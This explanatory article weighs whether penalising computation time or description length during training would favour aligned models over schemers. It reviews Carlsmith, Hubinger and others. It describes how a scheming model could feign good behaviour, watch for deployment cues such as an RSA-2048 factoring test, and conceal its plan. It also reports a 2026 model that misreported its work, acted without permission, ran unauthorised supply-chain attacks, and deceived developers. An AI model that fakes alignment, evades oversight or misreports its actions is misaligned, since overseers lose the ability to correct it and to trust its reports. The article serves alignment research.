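# Speed, size and sparsity penalties as a defence against deceptive AI models

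## What does it mean to penalise deception through computation?

A computation penalty lowers an AI model's score during training according to the resources the model uses, such as the time it takes to run or the number of parts it contains. Developers have practical reasons to want small, fast models, but since 2018 a handful of AI safety researchers have also discussed these penalties as a defence against deception. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims has to do some reasoning that an honest model can leave out, so penalising computation might make training favour the honest model. Most of the work on this idea is theoretical, and much of it first appeared as posts on internet forums.

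### What the loss measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, and uses a formula to turn the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would help, adjusting all the weights accordingly, and moving on to the next batch of examples. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in a similar way, but to raise the reward the model earns for how well it carries out a task.

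The loss depends on the network's outputs. The reasons behind an output affect the loss only if they change the output, so a deceptive model that produces the same outputs as an honest one gets the same loss.

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves a goal it hides. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether ordinary training would produce such models, Carlsmith (2023) sets three conditions. The model understands that it is in training and what training rewards. It cares about something that happens after the episode, his term for the stretch of behaviour that training scores. And it pursues reward now because it expects this to bring it, or other AI systems, more power later. Carlsmith uses "goals" to mean only that the system is best understood as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, which implies nothing about feelings. Older texts use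 "deceptively aligned model" or "daemon" for roughly the same thing.

An aligned model does the intended task because it aims to do it. Carlsmith's nearest category is the "training saint", which pursues whatever the training process rewards. If developers reward the wrong thing, a training saint would sincerely pursue it and so would not be aligned. Carlsmith also allows for models that fit neither description, such as one that wants a high score on the current episode, or one that has picked up a nearby goal that happened to earn reward. Both can be dangerous and can deceive without being schemers.

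*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example, which Carlsmith reprints, of why the loss cannot separate a schemer from an aligned model. Developers train a robot to go to place A, but it ends up with a long-term goal of going to place B. It faces two training episodes and then three deployment episodes, during which nobody updates its weights. If it heads for B in training, gradient descent will alter it until it heads for A, so its best plan is to go to A twice and then to B three times. A robot that just wants to go to A would behave the same way in the two training episodes and get the same loss. Making the loss formula stricter does not help, because the two robots' behaviour in training does not differ. Extra training episodes help only if the schemer mistakes one of them for deployment.

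### What settles a tie

If several models would do equally well, the one that training produces depends on inductive bias, which is the tendency of a training process to favour some models over others for reasons other than the observed data. For example, both a straight line and a very wiggly curve can pass close to a row of dots that lie roughly on a line, but neural networks tend to find something closer to the line. Carlsmith mentions a more surprising case called "epoch-wise double descent". A network reaches zero error on its training data while still doing badly on new data, but with further training its error on new data falls again. Since the earlier and later networks fit the training data equally well, one explanation is that the extra training gave the inductive bias more time to take effect.

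Nobody knows whether this bias favours a schemer or an aligned model. The usual reason for worry is a counting argument. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, but only a few would make it aligned, so a process that picked at random among well-performing models would mostly pick schemers. Carlsmith takes a loose version of this argument seriously but distrusts the strict one, because training does not pick at random. In his toy example, there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can cut the field at least in half. A preference for non-schemers worth 100 extra steps would then be enough to overcome the odds, and a very large training run may involve more than a million steps (a figure he got from an informal conversation). He puts the chance that baseline methods would turn a capable, goal-directed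 model into a schemer at about 25 per cent, which he calls a gut estimate.

If a modest but consistent preference against scheming can overcome very lopsided odds, the next question is whether developers could create one. Training may already do so to some extent. Reasoning about when to defect uses capacity that could have gone into the task, so a schemer might have a slightly higher loss and be selected against. But this requires training to use the model's full capacity. A model with spare capacity, which Carlsmith calls "slack", can scheme without doing worse in training. A deliberate penalty would add the most where there is slack.

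### Putting a price on computation

The simplest way to add the preference is to change what gradient descent minimises:

total = task loss + λ × cost

The cost is some measure of the model's computation or size. The developer chooses the number λ (lambda), which sets how much extra loss is worth accepting to reduce the cost by one unit.

Suppose an aligned model and a schemer both reach a task loss of 0.10. The aligned model uses 100 units of computation. The schemer uses 104, because it also has to work out that behaving well serves its purposes and check whether it is still in training. If the penalty weight λ is zero, both models have a total of 0.10. If λ is 0.001, the aligned model's total is 0.10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.200 and the schemer's is 0.10 + 0.001 × 104 = 0.204. The penalty therefore favours the aligned model by 0.004, which is λ times the difference in computation.

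That margin is the penalty's only effect, and other differences between the models can outweigh it. Suppose the schemer is slightly better at the task, with a loss of 0.095. Its total becomes 0.199, which is again lower than the aligned model's. The developer can respond by raising λ, and any value above 0.00125 puts the aligned model back ahead of the schemer. But λ penalises useful thinking too. Suppose there is also a third, cruder model with a loss of 0.15 that uses only 40 units of computation. At λ = 0.001 its total is 0.190, which already beats both of the others, and the aligned model stays ahead of it only while λ is below about 0.00083. With these three candidates, no value of λ selects the aligned model. A penalty can work only if there is a range of λ high enough to rule out the schemer and low enough to keep a capable model, and whether such a range exists depends on the models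 available.

The four extra units are an invented figure, and the true difference may be much smaller. Carlsmith roughly estimates it at about 0.1 per cent of the computation, assuming that a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence and that a schemer needs at least ten of them to decide to play along. The schemer in the example above would then use 100.1 units, and the margin would be 0.0001. He thinks other influences on the outcome, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh differences of this size.

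The comparison also treats training as a choice of the model with the lowest total penalty from a set of finished models. But gradient descent starts from one set of weights and changes them in small steps. If it reaches a scheming model early on, it may stay there even though an aligned model with a lower total penalty exists.

A penalty on computation can target running time, number of parts or length of description. These measures can rank the same two models differently, and some may well penalise the schemer less than the other model. Developers could also apply the pressure without adding a term to the objective. Carlsmith lists tighter time limits, less access to computing power, and making models plan on scratchpads that people can read.

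### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from the theory of prediction. Solomonoff's method of induction, an idealised way to predict how a sequence continues, favours data that short programs can produce. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a speed prior instead, which Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define as essentially a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings that no program can compute efficiently. Safety researchers later used the name for any preference for fast programs. Christiano (2018) first raised the question about deception in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asking whether the smallest circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations) that solves a problem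 could be a schemer. He suspected that it could not, and he doubted that the question had much practical importance, since almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, answered that it could, given certain assumptions about tasks where the fastest solution is itself a search for a good model, and concluded that penalising running time "can't be the entire solution". At the end of 2021 the Alignment Research Center considered computation penalties in its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Several forum posts in 2022 then explored how to impose a preference for speed and make it carry over to the programs a model finds for itself. By then, according to the forum summary *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, Hubinger accepted that schemers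 are slower but thought that models pushed to use less computation would perform too poorly to compete. Carlsmith discussed the proposal briefly in 2023. He guessed that the time a schemer wastes outweighs any advantage it has in simplicity, which would mean that even mild pressure towards speed might be enough, but he shared the worry about performance.

### Deception in the models of 2026

In 2018 deceptive models were hypothetical. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had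 not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile tested GPT-6 Astra, the underlying model, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts. In some runs it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds, then took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may at times have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

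Frontier models do deceive people, at least under test, and a newer version can be worse than the older one. But as Carlsmith stresses, deception alone does not amount to scheming. Careless training can produce plenty of deception with no hidden plan behind it. If the people or programs that grade a model's work reward reports that look good, the model will learn to make its reports look good. GPT-6.1 Astra is, if anything, an unlikely schemer, because it did badly on OpenAI's alignment tests, which a competent schemer would have passed.

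A penalty on computation does not discourage all deception, because some deception takes little computation. Suppose a coding model says that it ran a set of checks when it did not. The false report takes a few words, and running the checks would have taken far more computation. The penalty gives this model no reason to be honest and, if the graders seldom verify such reports, probably makes lying slightly more advantageous. The argument for a penalty relies on the extra reasoning that a hidden long-term plan requires, and this shortcut needs no such plan.

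According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Jain promised to investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, while future GPT-6 models keep the same base model. This training may well reduce false reports that graders can catch. It would not by itself remove a schemer, which earns the same reward as an aligned model for as long as it expects someone to check. Engadget mentions no penalty on computation among OpenAI's plans. Carlsmith discusses biasing training towards speed as a way to avoid schemers, but names no laboratory that has adopted it for that purpose.

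## Which quantity would be penalised?

The formula task loss + λ × cost leaves open what the cost is. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger includes under "the speed prior" some preferences that count steps of computation and others that count parts. Write t(x) for the number of steps a model takes on an input x. The main candidates are:

- Average running time: the mean of t(x) over a chosen distribution of inputs, such as the training data.
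- Maximum running time: the largest value of t(x) for any input.
- Circuit size: the number of gates in a circuit, where a gate is a simple operation such as AND or XOR on two bits.
- Circuit depth: the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If gates that do not depend on one another work at the same time, this is how long the circuit takes.
- Number of nonzero weights: a zero weight has the same effect as no connection, so this counts the connections in a neural network.
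- Two-part description length: L(M) + L(D | M). L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model M, and L(D | M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the training answers D for someone who already has the model.

If a model gives probability q to the right answer, recording that answer takes −log<sub>2</sub> q bits. This is 0 bits for a model that is certain and right, and 1 bit for a model that guesses at random between two answers. L(D | M) is the total over the training data, which is the ordinary prediction loss, so two-part description length has the form task loss + λ × cost with λ set to 1. Statisticians call the rule of choosing the model with the smallest sum "minimum description length". Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) lists it among the practical ideas that Solomonoff's theory of induction helped to inspire.

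### One task under every measure

Suppose the task is to find the parity of 16 bits, which means outputting 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. An XOR gate does this for two bits. There are at least four ways to do it for 16:

- A chain combines the first two bits, combines the result with the third bit, and so on, using 15 XOR gates in a line.
- A tree combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, using 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 XOR gates in four layers.
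- A lookup table stores the answer for each of the 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible inputs and reads off the right one in a single step.
- A loop is a short program that keeps a running answer and updates it once per bit, in 16 steps.

| Method | Running time (steps) | Circuit size (gates) | Circuit depth | Nonzero weights | Bits to write down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 15 | 15 | 15 | 315 | 150 |
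| Tree | 15 | 15 | 4 | 105 | 150 |
| Lookup table | 1 | about 197,000 | 32 | about 590,000 | 65,536 |
| Loop | 16 | 16 | 16 | 7 | about 50 |

Each of the four methods does the same amount of work on every input, so its average running time equals its maximum. The time column assumes a computer that does one operation at a time and can fetch any table entry in one step. As a circuit, the loop becomes 16 gates in a line. The lookup table becomes a circuit that halves the list of stored answers 16 times, once for each input bit, using three gates for each choice between two answers.

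A small block of a neural network can compute the XOR of a and b with seven nonzero weights, as r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), where r turns negative numbers into zero and the −1 counts as a weight. The tree uses 15 of these blocks. The chain also uses 15, but in a plain layered network it needs another 210 weights to carry bits forward to the layers that use them. A network that can feed its output back into itself can run the loop with one block used 16 times. The table needs a separate unit for each of the 32,768 inputs with an odd number of ones, and each unit has up to 18 weights.

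For the last column, listing the wiring takes about 10 bits per gate. The 50 bits for the loop are a guess, since the true figure depends on the programming language.

The lookup table has the shortest running time but does worst on every other measure. The tree has the lowest depth. The chain and the tree are the same size, and no circuit of two-input gates can be smaller, because each gate merges at most two signals into one and there are 16 to merge. The loop uses the fewest weights and bits, but it is the slowest of the four on a computer that does one thing at a time.

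All four always give the right answer, so L(D | M) is zero for each of them. A model that guesses takes almost no bits to write down, but its L(D | M) is 1 bit per training example. With 1,000 examples its total is about 1,000 bits, compared with 50 for the loop, 150 for the tree and 65,536 for the table. By description length, memorising every answer is worse than guessing until there are more than 65,536 examples. Counting nonzero weights is a slightly different test because it ignores how many digits each weight has, and a single weight with enough digits can store a lot of information.

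### Why time alone is not enough

Hubinger points out that a strong enough penalty on running time leads to a lookup table that memorises everything. In training, the table only has to contain the training inputs, so it is useless on any others. Writing a loop out in full is a milder version of this. It turns the 16-step loop into the 15-step chain, which saves a step but no longer works for 17 bits.

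Hubinger says that a strong penalty on circuit depth has the same result. A commenter on his post disagreed, because the depth of a lookup table grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, while some functions need only a fixed depth. With two-input gates, the commenter is right about parity, where the table has depth 32 and the tree has depth 4. But if a gate can take any number of inputs, 32,768 AND gates feeding one OR gate compute parity in about two layers, and this circuit is in effect a lookup table. Units in a neural network do take many inputs, so Hubinger's concern partly applies to neural networks. The table network described above and a network that counts the ones with 16 units and 287 nonzero weights both have only one hidden layer, so a depth penalty gives no reason to prefer either.

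A pure time penalty also fails as a prior, because the probabilities a prior gives to programs must add up to 1. Adding instructions that never run makes a program longer but not slower, so infinitely many programs take the same time. If probability depends only on time, these programs all get the same probability, and infinitely many equal positive numbers do not add up to 1. Penalising length as well solves this. There are at most 2<sup>l</sup> programs of length l, so if each gets probability 2<sup>−2l</sup>, together they get at most 2<sup>−l</sup>, and the total over all lengths is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

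Circuit size needs no such addition. Only a finite number of circuits have a given number of gates, so the probabilities can add up to 1 if they fall quickly enough as size increases. Hubinger explains this by saying that the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. He thinks circuit size is the best option for defenders of speed priors, because it leaves no balance between speed and simplicity to tune. But he sees no clear reason why its built-in balance would be right for preventing deception, and no strong reason why it would be wrong.

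A real network has a fixed number of weights, so the infinite sum never arises in practice. But an equivalent problem remains, because if developers penalise only time, nothing stops the model from using all the storage it has.

### Schmidhuber's formula

Schmidhuber's speed prior combines length and time. It is based on a procedure called FAST, which runs every possible program on a machine whose programs are strings of bits. In phase i of FAST, every program p whose length l(p) is at most i bits runs for 2<sup>i − l(p)</sup> steps. In phase 3, for example, one-bit programs run for 4 steps, two-bit programs for 2 and three-bit programs for 1. Phase 4 restarts these programs, running them for 8, 4 and 2 steps, and also runs four-bit programs for 1 step.

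A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if

t ≤ 2<sup>i − l(p)</sup>, which is the same as l(p) + log<sub>2</sub> t ≤ i.

The first phase in which a program finishes is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, rounded up. One extra bit of length therefore delays a program as much as doubling its running time. The 50-bit loop for parity finishes in phase 50 + log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 54. The lookup table doesn't finish until about phase 65,536, even if reading it takes a single step.

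To turn this into a probability, Schmidhuber gives phase i a weight of 2<sup>−i</sup>, because each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Within a phase, each program has a weight of 2<sup>−l(p)</sup>, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of an output x is then

S(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> 2<sup>−i</sup> × Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−l(p)</sup>,

where the second sum covers the programs that produce x in phase i. One consequence is that all the outputs that no program can produce within t steps share a total probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

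This formula counts length twice, because a longer program is less likely to come up in the coin tosses and also gets less time to run. Filan and colleagues prove that S(x) is equal, up to a constant factor, to the sum of 2<sup>−2l(p)</sup>/t over all programs that produce x. The penalty on a program is therefore 2l(p) + log<sub>2</sub> t, which is 104 for the parity loop. They propose a variant that uses 2<sup>−l(p)</sup>/t, so the penalty is length plus the logarithm of time.

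Either version would do little against a schemer. If Carlsmith's rough estimate is right and scheming adds about 0.1 per cent to a model's computation, the added penalty is log<sub>2</sub> 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. Under the variant, a schemer whose description was one bit shorter than the aligned model's would be favoured even if it took almost twice as long to run. Under Schmidhuber's original formula, it could take almost four times as long. A penalty meant to prevent deception would have to give time far more weight.

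Developers also could not calculate either prior during training. Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can closely approximate either one in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the prior assigns the lower probability. That sequence would be quick to compute, so a predictor based on the prior should soon learn it. But the predictor would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

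### Fast on which machine?

Whether one program is faster than another depends on the computer. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Suppose it has to check whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. A machine with one tape can cross off every other zero and every other one on each pass, and reject the string if one count is ever odd while the other is even. The sequence of odd and even counts gives the binary digits of the starting number, last digit first (13 zeros give counts of 13, 6, 3 and 1, and 13 is 1101 in binary), so two different numbers must disagree at some point. A string of N symbols takes about log N passes of about N steps each, so the running time grows as N log N, and no one-tape method has a better rate of growth. A machine with two tapes can copy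 the zeros to its second tape and match them against the ones, which takes about N steps. For a million symbols, the one-tape machine needs about 20 passes and the two-tape machine only a few.

Computer scientists usually assume that any reasonable machine can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, such as squaring the number of steps. That is precise enough to separate easy problems from hopeless ones. But squaring turns 100 steps into 10,000, and the gap Carlsmith estimates is tiny by comparison. Two models this close could easily swap ranks on another machine, so a result about the fastest program on a Turing machine would not show which of two neural networks takes less computation to run.

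The lookup table also loses much of its advantage on a more realistic machine. Reading it takes one step only if the machine can reach every entry equally fast. The commenter on Hubinger's post suggested imagining a circuit in three-dimensional space, where gates take up room and signals take longer to travel along longer wires. A cube of 65,536 entries would be about 40 entries wide. Reaching a typical entry and returning the answer would take tens of steps, so the 16-step loop might be faster.

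### Average or maximum time

The choice between penalising average and maximum running time matters most when a model's running time varies between inputs. Suppose 90 of every 100 training inputs are easy and need 10 steps, while the other 10 are hard and need 100. An aligned model that does only the necessary work has a maximum of 100 steps and an average of 19. A schemer could spend 80 extra steps on every easy input, reasoning about how to avoid detection. Its average would rise to 91, but its maximum would still be 100, so a penalty on maximum time would be the same for both models.

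Paul Colognese makes this argument in a 2022 post, *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, and prefers the average for this reason. He applies it to anything a model does that does not help its performance, including idling. He hopes that for every program that wastes time this way, there is another that does the same useful work and nothing else. A penalty on the average would favour the second program, but he notes that this works only if training can find it.

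An average has its own weakness, because rare behaviour barely affects it. If the schemer did its 80 extra steps on only one input in a thousand, its average would rise by 0.08 steps. Extra work on inputs that never appear in training would not raise the average.

Average and maximum computation are the same in a circuit, because every gate operates on every input. They are also the same for one pass through an ordinary neural network, which performs the same multiplications for easy and hard questions. Colognese therefore treats a limit on the number of weights as a limit on maximum computation. A developer who wants to penalise average computation needs a model that can do less work on easy inputs.

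A depth penalty leaves a similar gap even when the amount of work never varies. Suppose a parity circuit contained a second tree of 15 gates that computed something else in parallel with the first. The circuit's depth would still be 4, so a depth penalty would not discourage the addition. Colognese raises this worry about wide neural networks, which can run many computations in parallel, some of which could serve deception. A size penalty would double, because the circuit would grow from 15 gates to 30.

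## Why might an honest model be faster but longer to describe?

Schemers may be another case, like the lookup table, where penalties on running time and description length favour different models. A schemer has to work out why it should behave well, which takes time that an aligned model can spend on the task. But an aligned model needs something in its weights that specifies what its developers want, while a schemer might get by with a much simpler goal and work out the rest. If both claims are true, a time penalty favours the aligned model and a length penalty favours the schemer.

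### The reasoning an aligned model can skip

Suppose developers are training a model to answer customers' questions, and the model secretly wants as many gold coins as possible in the long run. For each question, it has to:

- recall that it wants gold coins
- work out that it is in training, and that training would change a model that answered badly
- conclude that answering well now will bring more coins later
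- make sure that nothing in its answer reveals the plan

It then has to answer the question, which is where an aligned model starts.

The speed argument assumes that the schemer does the same useful work as some possible aligned model, that its reasoning about coins comes on top of that work, and that removing this reasoning would leave its answers in training unchanged. If all three assumptions hold, then for every schemer there is a faster model with the same training loss.

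Christiano's version in *Open question* is about circuits. If a schemer does some complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and the answer in training is always yes, a circuit could "just skip straight to the answer 'yes.'" Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to work out a one-bit answer, 40 gates to decide whether to give it, and three gates to choose between the honest answer and a harmful one. The 40 gates output 1 on every training input. Replacing them with a fixed 1 makes the three choosing gates unnecessary too, so the circuit shrinks from 1,043 gates to 1,000 and can no longer give the harmful answer. This is an intuition, not a proof, because the deciding and the useful work might share gates that can't simply be removed.

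How much time the extra reasoning takes depends on what the schemer does. Carlsmith thinks deciding to play along could be easy, since the model only has to notice that it will do better by its own goals if it avoids modification and gains power later. He is less sure that it is easy to tell when to stop playing along. He compares a schemer under heavy testing to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps and control much of what people read. Checking more carefully might help the schemer avoid a trap, but it leaves less capacity for the task.

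Active sabotage would slow a schemer down even more. Carlsmith compares a schemer to a spy in the Manhattan Project, who can pass for a loyal employee by doing the job but needs a cover story to damage the project. Keeping lies consistent also takes more effort than remembering what happened. But a schemer doesn't have to sabotage anything. If it behaves exactly like an aligned model until an obvious opportunity comes along, it has little to hide and would spend most of its extra time watching for that opportunity. It might also store the decision to behave well instead of making it again each time, which would weaken the speed argument.

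### Why a schemer might be shorter

By 2018, Christiano was convinced that schemers were a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs and ignores how long they run. His intuition was that "too much compute" caused the problem. If running time is not penalised, a short program can contain a simple goal and a general ability to reason, and then reason for as long as it needs to work out how to behave.

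*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, applies this to neural networks. It compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. A "Christ" has the same goals as its developers because their objective is written into it. A "Luther" has the goal of following some authority that reveals the objective, as Martin Luther followed the Bible. A "Pascal" is a schemer, which behaves well because it expects to be punished otherwise, like someone persuaded by Blaise Pascal's wager that believing in God is prudent.

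To compare their lengths, Hubinger splits each model into parts:

length = L(world model) + L(search procedure) + L(goal)

The world model is what the network knows about the world, and the search procedure finds actions that serve a goal. He assumes that these two parts are the same in all three models, because all three need to understand the world and get things done, so only the goal differs. A Christ has to contain the whole training objective. A Luther has to contain a pointer, which is an instruction for finding the objective in its world model. A Pascal can contain any goal that extends into the future, and the shortest such goal might be very short. As developers train for more complicated objectives, the Christ gets longer while the Pascal stays the same length, so at some point the Pascal should be shorter.

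A Pascal still has to know what its developers want in order to behave well. Hubinger argues that it doesn't need to store this knowledge separately in its weights, because it can work it out from its world model as it runs. The result exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing an input. This makes the model shorter to describe but slower to run.

The Luther seems to offer a similar saving, but Hubinger thinks a pointer is hard to get right. His example is a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule is a short pointer to "mother", but it fails if a human raises the duckling. A model that learns to do "whatever the human in that chair says" will also do badly when someone else sits in the chair, and each correction may make the model longer to describe. A schemer, by contrast, switches to the right behaviour as soon as it knows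 which behaviour training rewards.

If training picked models with probability 2<sup>−length</sup>, a schemer that was b bits shorter than an aligned model would be 2<sup>b</sup> times as likely. Hubinger describes alignment as b bits "underwater" in this case. At 10 bits, the odds against the aligned model are about 1,000 to 1, and he suggests a modest change to training might be enough. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to rebuild the training process. He did not know which figure was closer to the truth, but told a commenter he would be surprised if the gap was as small as one or two bits for almost any way of training.

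### How much length does a simple goal save?

Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, objected that the schemer also needs a pointer to what training rewards in order to plan on doing well in training. If that pointer takes up space in the schemer's world model, the schemer is no shorter to describe than an aligned model. If the pointer takes no extra space because a good world model contains it anyway, an aligned model can use the same pointer as its goal.

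Carlsmith tries to quantify this. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1 per cent of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. A schemer saves less than that, because it also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It saves only the difference between pointing at honesty as its goal and pointing at something simpler. If the world model contains 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, which is about a million billion, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, an aligned goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest goal, which is one twenty-billionth of the model.

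A 50-bit saving is large in Hubinger's terms. If the probability of a model were 2<sup>−length</sup>, that saving would make the schemer about a million billion times as likely. Hubinger and Carlsmith therefore disagree less about the size of the saving than about how strongly training responds to it. Carlsmith does not assume that training picks models in proportion to their simplicity. He finds it more plausible that a shorter algorithm helps by freeing parameters for other uses, in which case saving 50 parameters in a trillion would make almost no difference.

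Carlsmith also thinks the length argument leads to an odd prediction. If training selects hard for simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't matter, the winning schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins and never involved hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and thinks goals connected with training are more likely. But if being prominent in training makes a goal easier for the network to adopt, the intended goal becomes easier to adopt too.

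Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against inferring from "there are more schemers" that "training will probably produce one". They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits. A network trained to add 992 of these pairs could fit them all and give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the remaining 99,999,008. Almost every function that fits the training problems is therefore useless on the others. By this reasoning, a network should almost never learn to add, but in practice networks do. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that get almost everything right in training and do no better than chance on new data, so networks can reach bad solutions. Ordinary training passes close to these solutions but ends up at one that works.

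The parody refutes the claim that training picks evenly among the models that fit. Networks that generalise well to new sums are evidence against memorising, but a schemer would also answer new test questions correctly without needing to memorise anything. The parody therefore does not settle whether training is biased against schemers.

Belrose and Pope have a separate objection to the argument from simplicity. If "simple" means short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely models, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use it to work out which models are likely. An argument about length has to measure length independently and then show that training favours models that are short by that measure. Belrose and Pope also briefly give two reasons to expect a bias against scheming. Modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with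 long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle cue. Both points are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment on a schemer.

Their most basic objection is to the assumption that a model's goal is a separate part of it. They doubt that training would produce a general search procedure that can take any goal, because such a procedure keeps knowledge that is useless for the current goal and gives up shortcuts that work only for that goal. If a model's aims consist of thousands of habits learned from the task, replacing "answer customers well" with "get gold coins" saves little, because the model still needs the habits. Carlsmith makes a related point by comparing two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking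 bricks and one because he will be paid at the end. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be the better bricklayer, though he calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

### Three programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post of April 2022 whose author is now anonymous, makes the trade-off between time and length explicit. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three short programs that use the same search procedure and the same knowledge of the world:

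- The fast honest program stores a description of what training rewards, and searches for actions that achieve it.
- The simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal. It considers its present situation together with the outside world, realises that it has to pass training to get out, works out what training rewards, and does that.
- The fast deceptive program stores the simple goal, the description of what training rewards, and a test for whether it has left training. It uses the description until the test succeeds, and then switches to the simple goal.

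A deceptive model might test whether anyone has found the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for developers to factor in order to fool it. "Honest" here means only that the program has no hidden goal, so an honest program is not always aligned.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the shared search procedure and knowledge take 1,000 bits, the description of what training rewards takes 50, the simple goal (with the instruction to consider the outside world) takes 5, and the test for deployment takes 20. The honest program is then 1,050 bits long, the simple deceptive one 1,005 and the fast deceptive one 1,075. Suppose also that the honest program takes 1,000,000 steps, working everything out from the simple goal adds 100,000, and the test adds 1,000.

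| Program | Length (bits) | Time (steps) | Total at 0.0001 bits per step | Total at 0.001 bits per step | Total using log<sub>2</sub> of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast honest | 1,050 | 1,000,000 | 1,150 | 2,050 | 1,069.9 |
| Simple deceptive | 1,005 | 1,100,000 | 1,115 | 2,105 | 1,025.1 |
| Fast deceptive | 1,075 | 1,001,000 | 1,175.1 | 2,076 | 1,094.9 |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so it loses to it at any price. The simple deceptive program is 45 bits shorter and 100,000 steps slower. If each step costs λ bits, the honest program wins when

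1,050 + 1,000,000λ < 1,005 + 1,100,000λ,

which means that λ has to be more than 45/100,000 = 0.00045 bits per step. This is the exchange rate at which the honest program's extra length and the deceptive program's extra time are worth the same.

If the penalty uses the logarithm of running time, as in Schmidhuber's formula, taking 10 per cent longer adds only log<sub>2</sub> 1.1, or 0.14 bits, and the simple deceptive program's total penalty is almost 45 bits lower than the honest program's.

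A penalty per step can also fail if scheming takes little time. If the simple deceptive program were only 0.1 per cent slower than the honest one, in line with Carlsmith's rough estimate, the penalty at which the two programs score equally would rise a hundredfold to 0.045 bits per step. The honest program's million steps would then add 45,000 bits to its score, compared with 1,050 for its length. That is close to penalising time alone, which favours lookup tables.

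The post's author expects the time saved by storing a fact to outweigh the extra description length, at most reasonable exchange rates between the two. The intuition is that a model that has to search for the fact will consider several wrong candidates first. Chess programs offer a rough analogy. Programmers have steadily added better rules of thumb, which take up space, and a program without a few years of these improvements needs vastly more computing power to keep up. The author calls the intuition vague and suggests measuring how much computation models need to rediscover a fact.

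Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for a real network. By his figures, scheming uses about 0.1 per cent of the model's computation, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. For the schemer to have the advantage, a saving in parameters would have to matter a thousand times as much as the same percentage saving in computation, and he sees no reason to expect that. But an ordinary network does the same amount of computation on every input, so extra steps that fit within its layers may not slow it down.

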